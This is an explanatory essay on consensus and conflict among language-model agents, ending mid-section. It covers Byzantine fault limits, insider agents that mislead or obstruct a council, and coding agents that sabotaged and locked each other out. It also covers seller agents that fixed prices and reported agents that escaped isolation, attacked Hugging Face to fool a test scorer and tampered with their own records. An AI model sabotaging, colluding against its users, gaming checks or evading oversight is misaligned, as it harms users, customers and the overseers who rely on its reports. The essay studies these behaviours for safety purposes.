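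The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. Four led to different preferences or a different decision, including three that ended in a different final decision. Most of the changes altered the wording but not the outcome. The researchers selected these cases, so the figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. A single model writing a long answer might also branch in this way.

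Shimao and colleagues do not claim that they have proved chaos in the mathematical sense, or that every committee is unstable. The distance between two sets of preferences has a maximum, so it cannot keep growing exponentially. The practical problem for someone relying on a committee's advice is that two people could submit the same case in slightly different words and receive opposite recommendations.

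### What variety costs

Sela's results show the same trade-off. For each kind of council, the table gives the most common result and the chance that two randomly chosen runs had the same result, counting a tie as a separate result.

| | Most frequent result | Two runs match |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare, one model | Intensive programme, 25 of 25 | 100% |
| Child welfare, mixed models | Intensive programme, 32 of 35 | 83% |
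| Housing, one model | Public housing, 23 of 25 | 84% |
| Housing, mixed models | Rent control, 15 of 35 | 31% |

On child welfare, mixing models added minority votes but rarely changed the winner. On housing, where no option was clearly ahead, mixing models made the verdict hard to reproduce. It seems to destabilize verdicts most when the options are closely matched, because a few votes can then decide the outcome.

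The steadier council isn't necessarily better. A council made of one model may choose public housing every time because that model's training favours it. People who run the mixed council more than once can at least see from its changing verdict that the question is close. But someone who sees only one run, in which rent control wins, can't tell that public housing won almost as often.

A company could therefore put the question to a mixed council many times, in several wordings, and report how often each option won and which values supported it. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar design for a single discussion, which must end in a shared position or an explicit account of the remaining disagreement. The company should fix the wordings and the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, whoever submits the question can keep asking until the council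 gives the answer they want, much as someone can steer a council by choosing the order of its votes.

### When an agreement has lasted long enough

A council that has to act can't always wait for dozens of runs. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* describes a way to separate stable from passing agreement within one discussion. The system accepts an answer only when *α* members give it for *β* rounds in a row. In a council of three with *α* and *β* both set to 2, two members might answer 17 in the first round, and two might answer 13 in the second and third. The system would then accept 13 after the third round.

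On school mathematics, accepting the first majority gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time, and waiting for a second round raised this to about 98 per cent. Waiting for a third or fourth round did not improve accuracy further.

The paper's proof that answers keep improving assumes that a member who reads the others' answers will do at least as well as the best of those answers. In the paper's tests, a weak model improved greatly after reading a strong model's reasoning, and the strong model rarely changed its answers. But the assumption fails in experiments such as the one by Choi and colleagues, where discussion made copies of a model much worse at arithmetic. On a policy question, it also isn't clear which answer is best.

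Requiring an agreement to last two rounds also does little to detect the problems that Sela and Shimao and colleagues found. If seven copies of a model share a bias, they will probably still agree in the next round, so a false consensus passes the test. An agreement can also last to the end of one discussion even though a slight rewording would have led to a different agreement. The rule usefully protects a council from acting on a hasty majority, but it can't replace checking the members' reasoning or running the question again.

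### Who shapes a coalition's agreement

Sela's evaluators and the committees of Shimao and colleagues judged options that someone else had written, whereas political parties forming a government have to write the agreement themselves. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated such talks among N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld, the three parties that formed a government in the Belgian region of Flanders after the 2019 election. The researchers chose the parties in advance, so the simulation shows who shapes an agreement but not who would join a coalition or walk out.

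Models that are only told to be partisan tend to drift towards neutrality, so the researchers trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 for each party. The training favoured answers based on the party's manifesto over neutral or opposing ones. Another agent played the *formateur*, the politician who leads coalition talks. It drafted an agreement on each of 22 policy topics and revised it over four rounds. The formateur used the version trained for N-VA, the largest party, but was told to act as a neutral broker. It also received figures for each party's bargaining power.

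Another language model then traced every clause back to the manifestos. The researchers gave a party three points for a commitment that survived intact, two for a weakened one and one for a compromise that combined several parties' ideas. Across three simulations, N-VA averaged 40.0 per cent of the points, CD&V 31.8 per cent and Open Vld 28.2 per cent. Their real shares of the coalition's seats were 50.0, 27.1 and 22.9 per cent, so the two smaller parties did somewhat better than their size would suggest.

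The ranking was the same in all three simulations, although the agreements varied. On poverty, for example, the three runs produced 53, 28 and 14 proposals. As with the health committee's chair, the agent that pulls the arguments together seems to affect the outcome. In early tests, a formateur without partisan training favoured the moderate parties, even when it had the figures for bargaining power. But N-VA was both the largest party and the source of the formateur's training, so the results do not show how much each contributed to its lead.

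About 28.9 per cent of the clauses were not based on any party's manifesto. Most of these first appeared during the negotiation, and many contained invented budgets, percentages or deadlines. Real negotiators also come up with new ideas, and no human expert checked the automated tracing of clauses to manifestos. Still, when every party accepts a clause that none was assigned to seek, the consensus is false, and it is hard to notice because no party has a reason to object.

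## One member that lies or blocks

An insider is a member that tries to make the group fail. In most of the experiments so far, members could be wrong or too quick to agree, but they had no such aim. An insider has good reason to present its dispute with the others as one about facts, because an open conflict of aims would expose it. The number of sound members needed to withstand an insider depends on whether it can only corrupt the messages they receive or can also change their minds.

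### Why three members cannot withstand one liar

Computer scientists studied corrupted messages first, because a broken machine can send different information to different parts of a system. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that three computers cannot in general tolerate one such fault, although most people had assumed they could. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold the result as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who surround a city and communicate by messenger.

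The same problem can arise on the grid. Suppose only A can read the sensor, and A tells B and C either "overloaded" or "normal". If B and C are both honest, they should act on the same reading. If A is honest, any honest member should act on the reading A sent. To guard against lies, B and C tell each other what they heard from A.

| | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B that A said |
|---|---|---|---|
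| C is the liar | overloaded | overloaded | normal |
| A is the liar | overloaded | normal | normal |

B receives the same two messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. When C is the liar, A is honest, so B must act on "overloaded". B therefore also acts on "overloaded" when A is the liar. In that second case, C receives "normal" from A and "overloaded" from B, just as it would if A were honest and B were lying, so C must act on "normal". B and C split, although both are honest and followed the procedure. Further rounds of messages don't help, because a consistent liar can keep the two cases looking alike.

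### Four members and signed messages

With a fourth member, D, A sends its reading to the other three, each of them passes on what it heard, and each acts on the majority of its three reports. If D lies, B still has "overloaded" from both A and C, which outvote D, and C is in the same position. If A lies by telling B and C "overloaded" and D "normal", all three honest members get two reports of "overloaded" and one of "normal", so they act together, though possibly on a false reading.

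In general, *n* members can withstand *f* liars only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

To see why, suppose that six members could withstand two liars. Three members could then each play the parts of two of the six. A single liar among the three would control only two parts, so the three would withstand one liar, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to rough agreement, such as when generals only need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

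Signed messages remove this limit. If A attaches a digital signature that nobody else can forge, C can't pretend that A told it "normal", because it has no such message with A's signature. If A signs both "overloaded" and "normal", B and C discover this when they compare messages, and both fall back on a default agreed in advance. Three members are now enough, and honest members can agree on what a sender said however many liars there are. If they then vote, though, they still need to outnumber the liars, which takes at least 2*f* + 1 members. A log that every member reads gives similar protection, since A can't tell B and C different things in it.

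A signature shows who sent a reading, but not whether it is true. If A's sensor is broken, these procedures can only make B and C use the same wrong value. Lamport and colleagues also argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That is too reassuring for the grid, where honest members might be evenly divided over a sensor that is plainly broken.

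### Honest members that fail to agree

The proofs assume that honest members follow the procedure exactly and get the same result from the same information. Language models may do neither. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a random number, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on any one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer its own number. Even without a liar, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded.

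The agents ran on two small Qwen models. The larger one succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. Instructions warning that liars might be present made agreement harder even when there were none, lowering the larger model's success rate from 75.4 per cent to 59.1 per cent.

The researchers then added between one and four insiders to a group of eight honest agents. The groups succeeded even less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid number. The insiders had to send everyone the same message, so they could not send conflicting messages as the traitor does in the three-generals problem. But they could withhold their votes. Ending the game took two-thirds of all votes, so if all four insiders in a group of twelve withheld theirs, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop.

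### A listener with one lying scout

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic tested whether an agent could work out which of its sources was lying. The agent, called the listener, made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The listener wasn't warned that a source might be unreliable.

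Anthropic compared the listener with two reference policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, including the false ones. "Learn who lies" excludes the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it, because one contradiction would not show which of the two scouts was lying. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while accuracy for Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy, "learn who lies".

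The test measured whether a model detects conflicts between reports. The scouts followed scripts, so the liar, unlike an insider in a council, could not adapt its story or argue with the listener.

### How much damage an insider can do

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, measured how often an insider prevented agreement. Three honest agents running on GPT-4o started at different points on a line and had ten rounds to gather at any single point on it. They succeeded in 95 per cent of games when the fourth member was also honest, in 86 per cent when it had instructions to obstruct them, and in 83 per cent when the researchers had trained it to do so. With 500 games in each condition, chance could explain the gap between the last two figures, but not the drop from 95 per cent. Results also varied with the honest agents' assigned personalities,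 and in one combination the group agreed more often with an insider than without one. The researchers did not test any defences against insiders.

Some of the same researchers later found much larger effects. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the honest agents ran on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. A newly trained insider cut their rate of agreement in a similar game from 46 to 14 per cent. In a second experiment, three honest members debated multiple-choice questions with an insider that tried to lead them to a particular wrong answer. The honest members' accuracy fell from 69 to 25 per cent.

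A group of four members with one liar satisfies the condition *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, but the condition does not protect members from being persuaded. In the debates, the researchers counted only the honest members' answers, so the insider could do damage only by changing their minds. Another language model read the debates to look for the insider and identified it in only 13 per cent of them. It also accused a member in 20.5 per cent of debates that had no insider, so an accusation was weak evidence.

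| Defence in the debates | Accuracy without an insider | Accuracy with the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25% |
| Ignore members with lower measured confidence than one's own | 68% | 32% |
| Ignore the least reliable reply, if it scores below one's own | 68% | 37% |
| Ignore the dissenting answer with least support | 68% | 46% |
| Train honest members to resist the insider | 71% | 69% |

Training nearly removed the effect and also worked against an insider from earlier research. However, Ju and colleagues did not retrain their insider to get around any of the defences, so these figures may overstate how well the defences work. In the consensus game, the insider cut agreement from 46 to 25 per cent when there was no filter, and the filter based on reliability did not help.

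The damage also depended on the model and on whom the insider could reach. In the consensus game, the insider was ineffective against one of six other models, and against groups in which it could communicate with only one member. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. A council of leading models might therefore resist an insider better, but models that are harder to persuade may also be harder to correct.

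Obstruction can be useful when the group itself is dangerous. An agent that secretly works to stop a coalition's planned attack is an insider threat to that coalition, and people would welcome a fall in agreement from 46 to 14 per cent. But these games required every honest agent to reach the same decision. A hostile coalition that can act without unanimous agreement might still go ahead.

### Why there is no right amount of trust

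A council that trusts lone dissenters more readily is easier to deceive. The best of the three filters defends against this by ignoring the least-supported answer, but it would also discard C's answer when C alone knows that the sensor failed a test. In the debates, this filter did almost no harm when there was no insider, because all the members had the same question in front of them. It could do far more harm in a hidden-profile test, where one member may hold the decisive fact.

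An insider can also do damage when no one believes it. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions honest members raise ten lone objections, four of them correct, and that ignoring a correct objection does ten times as much harm as following a false one. The council should follow lone objections whenever more than 1 in 11 is correct, so it should follow these. If an insider adds 90 false objections, only 4 in 100 are correct. The council then does better to ignore them all, and it loses the four useful warnings. It can keep those four only if it finds a way to tell them apart from the false ones.

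Anthropic points out that people don't rely on one general level of trust. People who manipulate others risk their reputations, courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and peer review exposes an author's claims to a reviewer's objections. These institutions change what people gain by lying, without making anyone a better judge of truth, and AI agents do not yet have equivalents.

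### Reputation

A council could keep a track record for each member. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a system that learns each agent's credibility from its contribution to past answers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, a public and verifiable history, from trust, the threshold someone sets before giving an agent a particular task. It proposes spending limits and mandatory oversight for low-trust agents.

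Track records work best when a council makes many similar decisions and soon learns which were right. Grid emergencies are rare, and an insider could behave well through hundreds of routine decisions and then lie in an emergency. The company could limit how much a good record counts in emergencies, but honest members' records would then count for less too.

A badly designed score may penalize useful dissent. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations, one method lowers trust in members whose votes decisively blocked a deal. That makes sense if most of the blocked deals were good. But if C stopped a needless shutdown, C would lose trust even though it was right. The company should score the objection only after it knows the state of the line.

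### Evidence that members can check

Members that can check claims independently may withstand many more faulty colleagues. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported that groups of seven language models often solved school mathematics problems even when six members were faulty, far beyond the one-third limit. This is consistent with the theorem because a competent model can redo a calculation, while the theorem's generals have no independent way to check an order. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose ten questions per task that strong models usually got right and weak ones got wrong, and the faulty members appear to have been weaker models rather than deliberate liars.

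Their proposed defence gives more weight to confident members, and one version relies on members' reported confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested that version with a liar that always claimed to be certain. In a group of seven, the four strong members' accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 85 to 17 per cent. When members instead scored the content of each other's replies, accuracy fell only from 83 to 82 per cent. This comparison used 30 questions. An adapted version of the same defence did much less well against the trained insider of Ju and colleagues.

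Asking members whether an objection sounds convincing is a weak test. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models judging persuasion gave weight to signs of credibility and undervalued novelty. A dishonest member can imitate these signs, while an honest dissenter's most useful contribution may be a new fact. Members should check any such fact outside the discussion, for example by fetching a maintenance record from the original database themselves.

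### Limits on vetoes

If every member has a veto, one insider can block every decision. To stop *f* insiders from doing this by withholding their votes, a group of *n* members must require no more than *n* − *f* votes for a decision. The threshold must also be high enough that insiders can't help pass two contradictory decisions by voting for both.

In a council of four with one insider, a threshold of three votes meets both requirements. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so for two decisions to pass, at least one honest member would have to support both. In a council of three, the threshold can be no higher than two, and two pairs may have only the insider in common. Counting votes therefore gives the same condition as before, *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

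However, a threshold of three out of four also stops a lone honest member from blocking a mistake. A compromise would be to let a member delay a decision once, for a fixed time, if it names a fact that the others can check. C could delay the shutdown for two minutes by citing the sensor's maintenance record. If the record doesn't show a failed test, the shutdown goes ahead and C's credibility falls.

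An insider could then delay a decision by two minutes but could not block it permanently. Whether the grid can tolerate that delay depends on how close the lines are to failing and what happens if the council does nothing. If a relay will shut off the district in five minutes unless the council overrides it, the council has time for two such delays but not three.

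## Agents with conflicting goals: sabotage, truces and price-fixing

An insider hides a goal that the rest of its group doesn't share, but agents can also have conflicting goals without deceit when each follows instructions from a different person. In August 2026 Anthropic published two experiments with such agents, both using copies of its Claude models. In one, agents that had to share a program sabotaged each other, and in the other, agents that had to compete as sellers fixed prices together.

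### Three agents and one program

The shared program was a *backend*, the part of a web service that runs on a server, and it was written in Python. The researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite it in different languages, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each copy had its own computer, but the backend ran on a fourth computer that all three could change. No copy started with any information about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

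A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), notes that the agents had full administrator rights but no built-in way to talk to each other. An agent in this position sees its finished work replaced by someone else's. Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, revoked their rivals' access to the shared computer, and disguised their own code as a rival's or as routine system software. One agent considered removing the others' rights and noted that this might harm "real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would make the service unusable.

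The agents wanted different things because they had different instructions. Evidence could not resolve that conflict, because the program could not be written in both Rust and Go. But the agents also wrongly believed that their rivals were saboteurs. In many episodes, they stopped fighting once they worked out that the others were following instructions too. Their goals were still incompatible, but each agent now had a reason to negotiate.

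### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. The last column below adds what each outcome would probably mean for three users who each asked for a different language.

| Outcome | How the episode ended | Likely result for the users |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | One user gets the language they asked for |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue | One user gets the language they asked for |
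| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict | Depends on what they agreed |
| Unsettled | None of these happened within four hours | No user can rely on the program |

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled, with dozens unsettled for each model. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

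In many truces, the agents removed the sabotage, left written apologies alongside their code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent admitted it had "behaved badly" while its peers had acted with integrity.

The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it reflects only how each episode ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, later reversed the lockout and then agreed to a truce. Such a truce depends on the restraint of an agent that has already won. If that agent had kept the others out, the episode would have counted as a victory by force. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better, and can resort to force sooner.

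These results can't show how often agents fight in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately gave them contradictory instructions and control of a shared machine. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that contradictory tasks and full administrator rights rarely occur together in normal use. Anthropic had seen the behaviour that inspired the test in a real deployment, but its report doesn't describe that case.

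### A tournament that the users never asked for

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled their conflict with a tournament, comparing how well the program performed in each language and letting the winner keep the codebase. In one episode, the Rust agent proposed the tournament because it expected Rust to win. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself not to let the others catch it "metric shopping", or choosing a measure that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

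Whether such a truce serves the agents' principals depends on why the instructions clashed. If one manager had issued all three by mistake, the manager might be happy with the fastest version, and the two losing agents would be right to stop. But if three teams each needed their own language, two of them would lose the work they had asked for without being consulted. Some teams had to lose out, since the backend could not move to three languages at once, but speed may not be what the teams care about most. A company whose programmers all know Go might prefer a slower program they can maintain to a faster one they can't.

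The agents could not tell from their instructions which of these situations they were in. If they had stopped and asked a human, the people concerned could have made the choice, but the agents settled it with a tournament. This comes close to collusion, because the agents cooperated at the expense of some of the people they served. The tournament was gentler than a lockout and probably did less damage to the program, but the two losing users would still not have got what they requested.

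*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that people should set the test for whether a job is done in advance, rather than letting the agents decide among themselves. People should also limit the agents' permissions and set rules for when work must stop, and the agents should be unable to change any of these. This would reveal the conflict between incompatible instructions before two users lost their work, though it wouldn't resolve it.

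Agents can also serve their users badly when the conflict is milder. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks for simulated users who shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the task, agents overrode other users' requests, made unsupported claims about other people, or stalled as the team grew.

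When agents shared a budget, Paliskara and colleagues got better results with a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. But naming one agent as chief executive made little difference when Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game. According to the commentary, this was because the chief executive had no power to cancel work or control resources. That is plausible, though a game is also much harder to divide up than a budget. A simpler fix worked for food orders, where software that stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task did.

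### Sellers that stopped competing

The pricing experiment used a *Bertrand game*. In the textbook version, several sellers offer the same product, each sets a price, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Suppose every seller pays 10 for a unit and they all charge 16. One of them can charge 15.99 and take all the customers. The sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 10 and nobody earns much.

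Three to eight agents played the game, each with the same wholesale price and instructions to maximize its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, one seller pointed out in the first round that a price war would burn "everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, the sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

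Reid and colleagues call open agreement *explicit collusion*. They use *tacit collusion* for cases where each seller merely watches the others' prices and concludes that competing hard isn't profitable. They also describe a hidden form, in which agents signal through their choice of words or the timing of their bids. Explicit collusion is the easiest to detect, but training agents not to collude openly may push them towards the other two forms.

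Sellers can also talk for harmless reasons. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counts a message as explicit collusion only if it proposes or accepts specific terms for what the agents sell to customers and the plan would harm customers or excluded competitors. Agreeing on a price floor or dividing up customers meets this test, but placing a joint order with a supplier does not.

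The evidence for collusion is stronger with the private channel than without it. Sellers with equal costs would also match prices if they competed fiercely, because they would all end up near 10. Matching at 16 would be collusion, but matching at 10.01 would not. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but does not report the prices, so its published results do not show how much customers would have lost.

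### When price-fixing lasts

Every member of a price-fixing group is tempted to undercut the others. Whether it does depends on how much it cares about future profits. Economists describe this with a *discount factor*, *δ*, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 is worth 90 now if it comes in the next round and 81 if it comes in the round after that.

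Let *n* sellers share a total profit of *Π* per round equally. If any of them undercuts the agreed price, all of them return to full competition for ever and earn nothing. A seller that keeps to the deal earns *Π*/*n* in every round, which is worth

(*Π*/*n*) × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *Π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)).

A seller that undercuts by a penny takes practically the whole *Π* once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the deal is at least as good if *Π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)) ≥ *Π*. Dividing both sides by *Π* and rearranging gives

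*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Three sellers therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.67, and eight need at least 0.875. Price-fixing is harder to sustain in a larger group because each seller gets a smaller share by cooperating, while the profit from undercutting is the same.

Now suppose customers buy 100 units per round and will pay up to 16 per unit. At that price, the group earns 600 per round.

| Discount factor | Value of keeping the deal, three sellers | Value of keeping the deal, eight sellers | Value of undercutting |
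|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 500 | 188 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 375 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 750 | 600 |

With a discount factor of 0.8, a group of three holds together and a group of eight falls apart.

The discount factor also has to reflect the chance that the game will end. If every round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, even a perfectly patient seller has a discount factor of only 0.9. Price-fixing is even harder to sustain if everyone knows which round will be the last. No seller has anything to lose by undercutting in that round, so the threat of future competition no longer restrains anyone in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

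*Π* drops out of the calculation, so the condition is the same for a price of 11 as for 16. The formula shows when a group can keep prices up, but not which price it will choose or whether it will form, since sellers that all expect competition have no reason to stop competing. A private channel helps because one seller can name a price and the others can accept it.

### What the formula leaves out

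The formula assumes that the other sellers notice undercutting after one round. If a seller can hide it for *k* rounds, for example by offering secret discounts, it takes the whole profit *k* times before the punishment starts. The condition then becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With a delay of two rounds, three sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.82, and eight need at least 0.94. A public price list helps customers compare prices, but it also removes the delay, which helps a price-fixing group catch members that undercut.

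Punishing for ever is also unrealistic, because once a price war has started, every seller would gain by ending it. If the sellers instead forgive each other after a fixed number of rounds, the price war must last long enough to cost an undercutter at least what it gained, which is *n* − 1 times its normal share. With a discount factor of 0.9, that takes at least 3 rounds for three sellers and at least 15 for eight. A group whose members forgive quickly can therefore be easier to break up than one whose members punish for longer.

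Sellers may also differ in patience. With equal shares, every seller has to be patient enough to meet the condition, so one impatient seller can break up the group. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found something similar with pairs of language models. Two patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, but collusion weakened when the agents differed. The choice of model mattered too. In one comparison, prices rose by 57 per cent with patient copies of a recent closed model and by 22 per cent with patient copies of DeepSeek-R1.

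A group that can bargain may be able to keep an impatient member by giving it a larger share of the profit. A seller with discount factor *δ* stays if its share is at least 1 − *δ*. If three sellers have discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, an equal third is too little for the first, which needs at least half. But if it gets 60 per cent of the profit and the others get 20 per cent each, all three do better by staying. Sellers would find it hard to arrive at such a division just by watching prices, which is one reason a private channel could make price-fixing last longer.

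Other kinds of difference can strengthen collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that when a larger language model competed with a smaller one, the larger could set a high price and the smaller would follow it. A company or regulator that mixes models to restore competition might therefore introduce a price leader instead.

The formula also assumes that the others always punish a member that refuses to cooperate. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms, all running on GPT-4, chose how much to produce, and the market set the price. The larger firms produced less than they would have under competition, which raised the price. The smallest produced more than its competitive amount and benefited from the higher price. It went unpunished because its output was too small to affect the price much. All five earned at least as much as they would have by competing,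 though not equally. So a member can refuse to cooperate without splitting the group or protecting its customers.

### What earlier pricing software did

Price-fixing by software is older than language models. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) traces the theory to Maskin and Tirole, who in 1988 identified ways for human sellers to keep prices high without an agreement. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs could do the same. Their programs used *Q-learning*, a method that tries out actions and comes to favour those that have earned more. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level and learned, without being programmed to, to punish rivals that cut prices and reward those that didn't. In later work, the pattern persisted even when the programs could observe each other only imperfectly.

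There is also evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after some adopted pricing software. Reid and colleagues report that margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in local markets with two or three stations, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. The formula suggests that collusion is likely in such small markets, because two sellers need a discount factor of only 0.5 to sustain it.

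Q-learning programs have to learn from experience that cutting prices invites retaliation. Language models may not need to, since Anthropic's sellers could explain the point to each other in the first round. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which profit-seeking firms run by language models, with a lasting memory of earlier rounds, came to divide up the market by specializing in different products, without communicating directly.

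Another difference is that people can read a language model's reasoning and give it instructions in ordinary words. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that sellers were sensitive to such instructions and tested a simple request to avoid collusion. Reading the reasoning may be less useful, as *Faithful yet Collusive* argues that it cannot reveal collusion among pricing agents. A colluding seller might honestly write that it is matching a rival's price to avoid a price war, but a lawful seller could sensibly think the same.

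### Why one group fought and the other cooperated

The software agents and the sellers differed in what they could gain by cooperating, what they knew about each other and how they could communicate.

| | Rewriting the program | Selling a product |
|---|---|---|
| What a deal offers the agents | An end to the damage, but only one language wins | Higher profit for every seller |
| Who bears the cost of the deal | Users whose language loses | Customers |
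| What agents know about the others at first | Nothing | That they are rivals with the same costs |
| How they can communicate | Notes in files and code | A private channel, or only a public price list |

The software agents could not share the backend the way sellers can share a higher profit. Suppose three equally strong agents fight, and in 30 per cent of fights nobody ends up with a working program. Each agent then has about a 23 per cent chance of getting its way. Drawing lots instead would raise that to 33 per cent, a modest gain for all of them. An agent that had already locked the others out would gain nothing from drawing lots.

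The Mythos agents undid lockouts, and the losers of the tournament conceded, so they must have cared about something besides their own instructions, perhaps keeping an agreement or avoiding further damage. If they had cared only about their instructions, the winners would have kept the others out, and the tournament's losers would have gone back on their word, since there were no later rounds in which the others could punish them. Such a truce depends on the model's character, which may explain why Mythos 5 reached one so much more often than Opus 4.6. Price-fixing doesn't require a cooperative character, because sellers can punish a cheat in later rounds, so a seller that is patient enough serves its own interest by keeping to the agreed price.

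What the agents knew also mattered. The sellers understood from the start that they were rivals and that a price war would hurt them all, whereas the software agents had already taken each other for attackers by the time they discovered they had rivals. Communication could correct that mistake, and it let the sellers form their group faster, although they also matched prices without a private channel.

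These conditions do not guarantee cooperation. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone betrays. Although the agents could talk and would all have gained by cooperating, they settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which ruined their combined score. The formula for price-fixing assumes that one seller can undercut while the rest keep their prices high. If identical copies all undercut at once, none captures the market and the price-fixing collapses anyway.

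Because the software and pricing experiments differed in several ways, we can't tell which difference mattered most. Researchers could find out more by telling the software agents about each other at the start, or by having sellers compete for a single contract they can't divide.

For now, operators have to consider who would benefit from the agents' cooperation. Telling coding agents about each other and giving them a shared log might prevent conflict over a server. Sellers could use the same kind of log to agree on prices and catch anyone who undercuts. A regulator that wants sellers to compete might delay publishing prices or pay some sellers to break the agreement, but similar measures would give the coding agents more reason to suspect each other.

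## Dissent among the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In Anthropic's experiments, researchers decided which agents would meet, but nobody set up this group, so it was a machine coalition with no aggregation rule. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how it formed and how its members reasoned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a research organisation.

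### How isolated agents became a group

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, which would make the task impossible for many agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

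The agents shared a service for installing software, and some discovered they could leave messages on it. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right code for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the code and fail them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have passed by handing in the codes they already had. Their mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended once it handed in its answer, and it normally could not tell the others its score.

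Much of the group's later work was therefore an attempt to fool a check that did not exist. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and some tampered with the records of their own actions. An agent that doubted the check existed and convinced the others might have removed the main reason for the attack, even without raising an ethical objection.

### Why almost everyone joined

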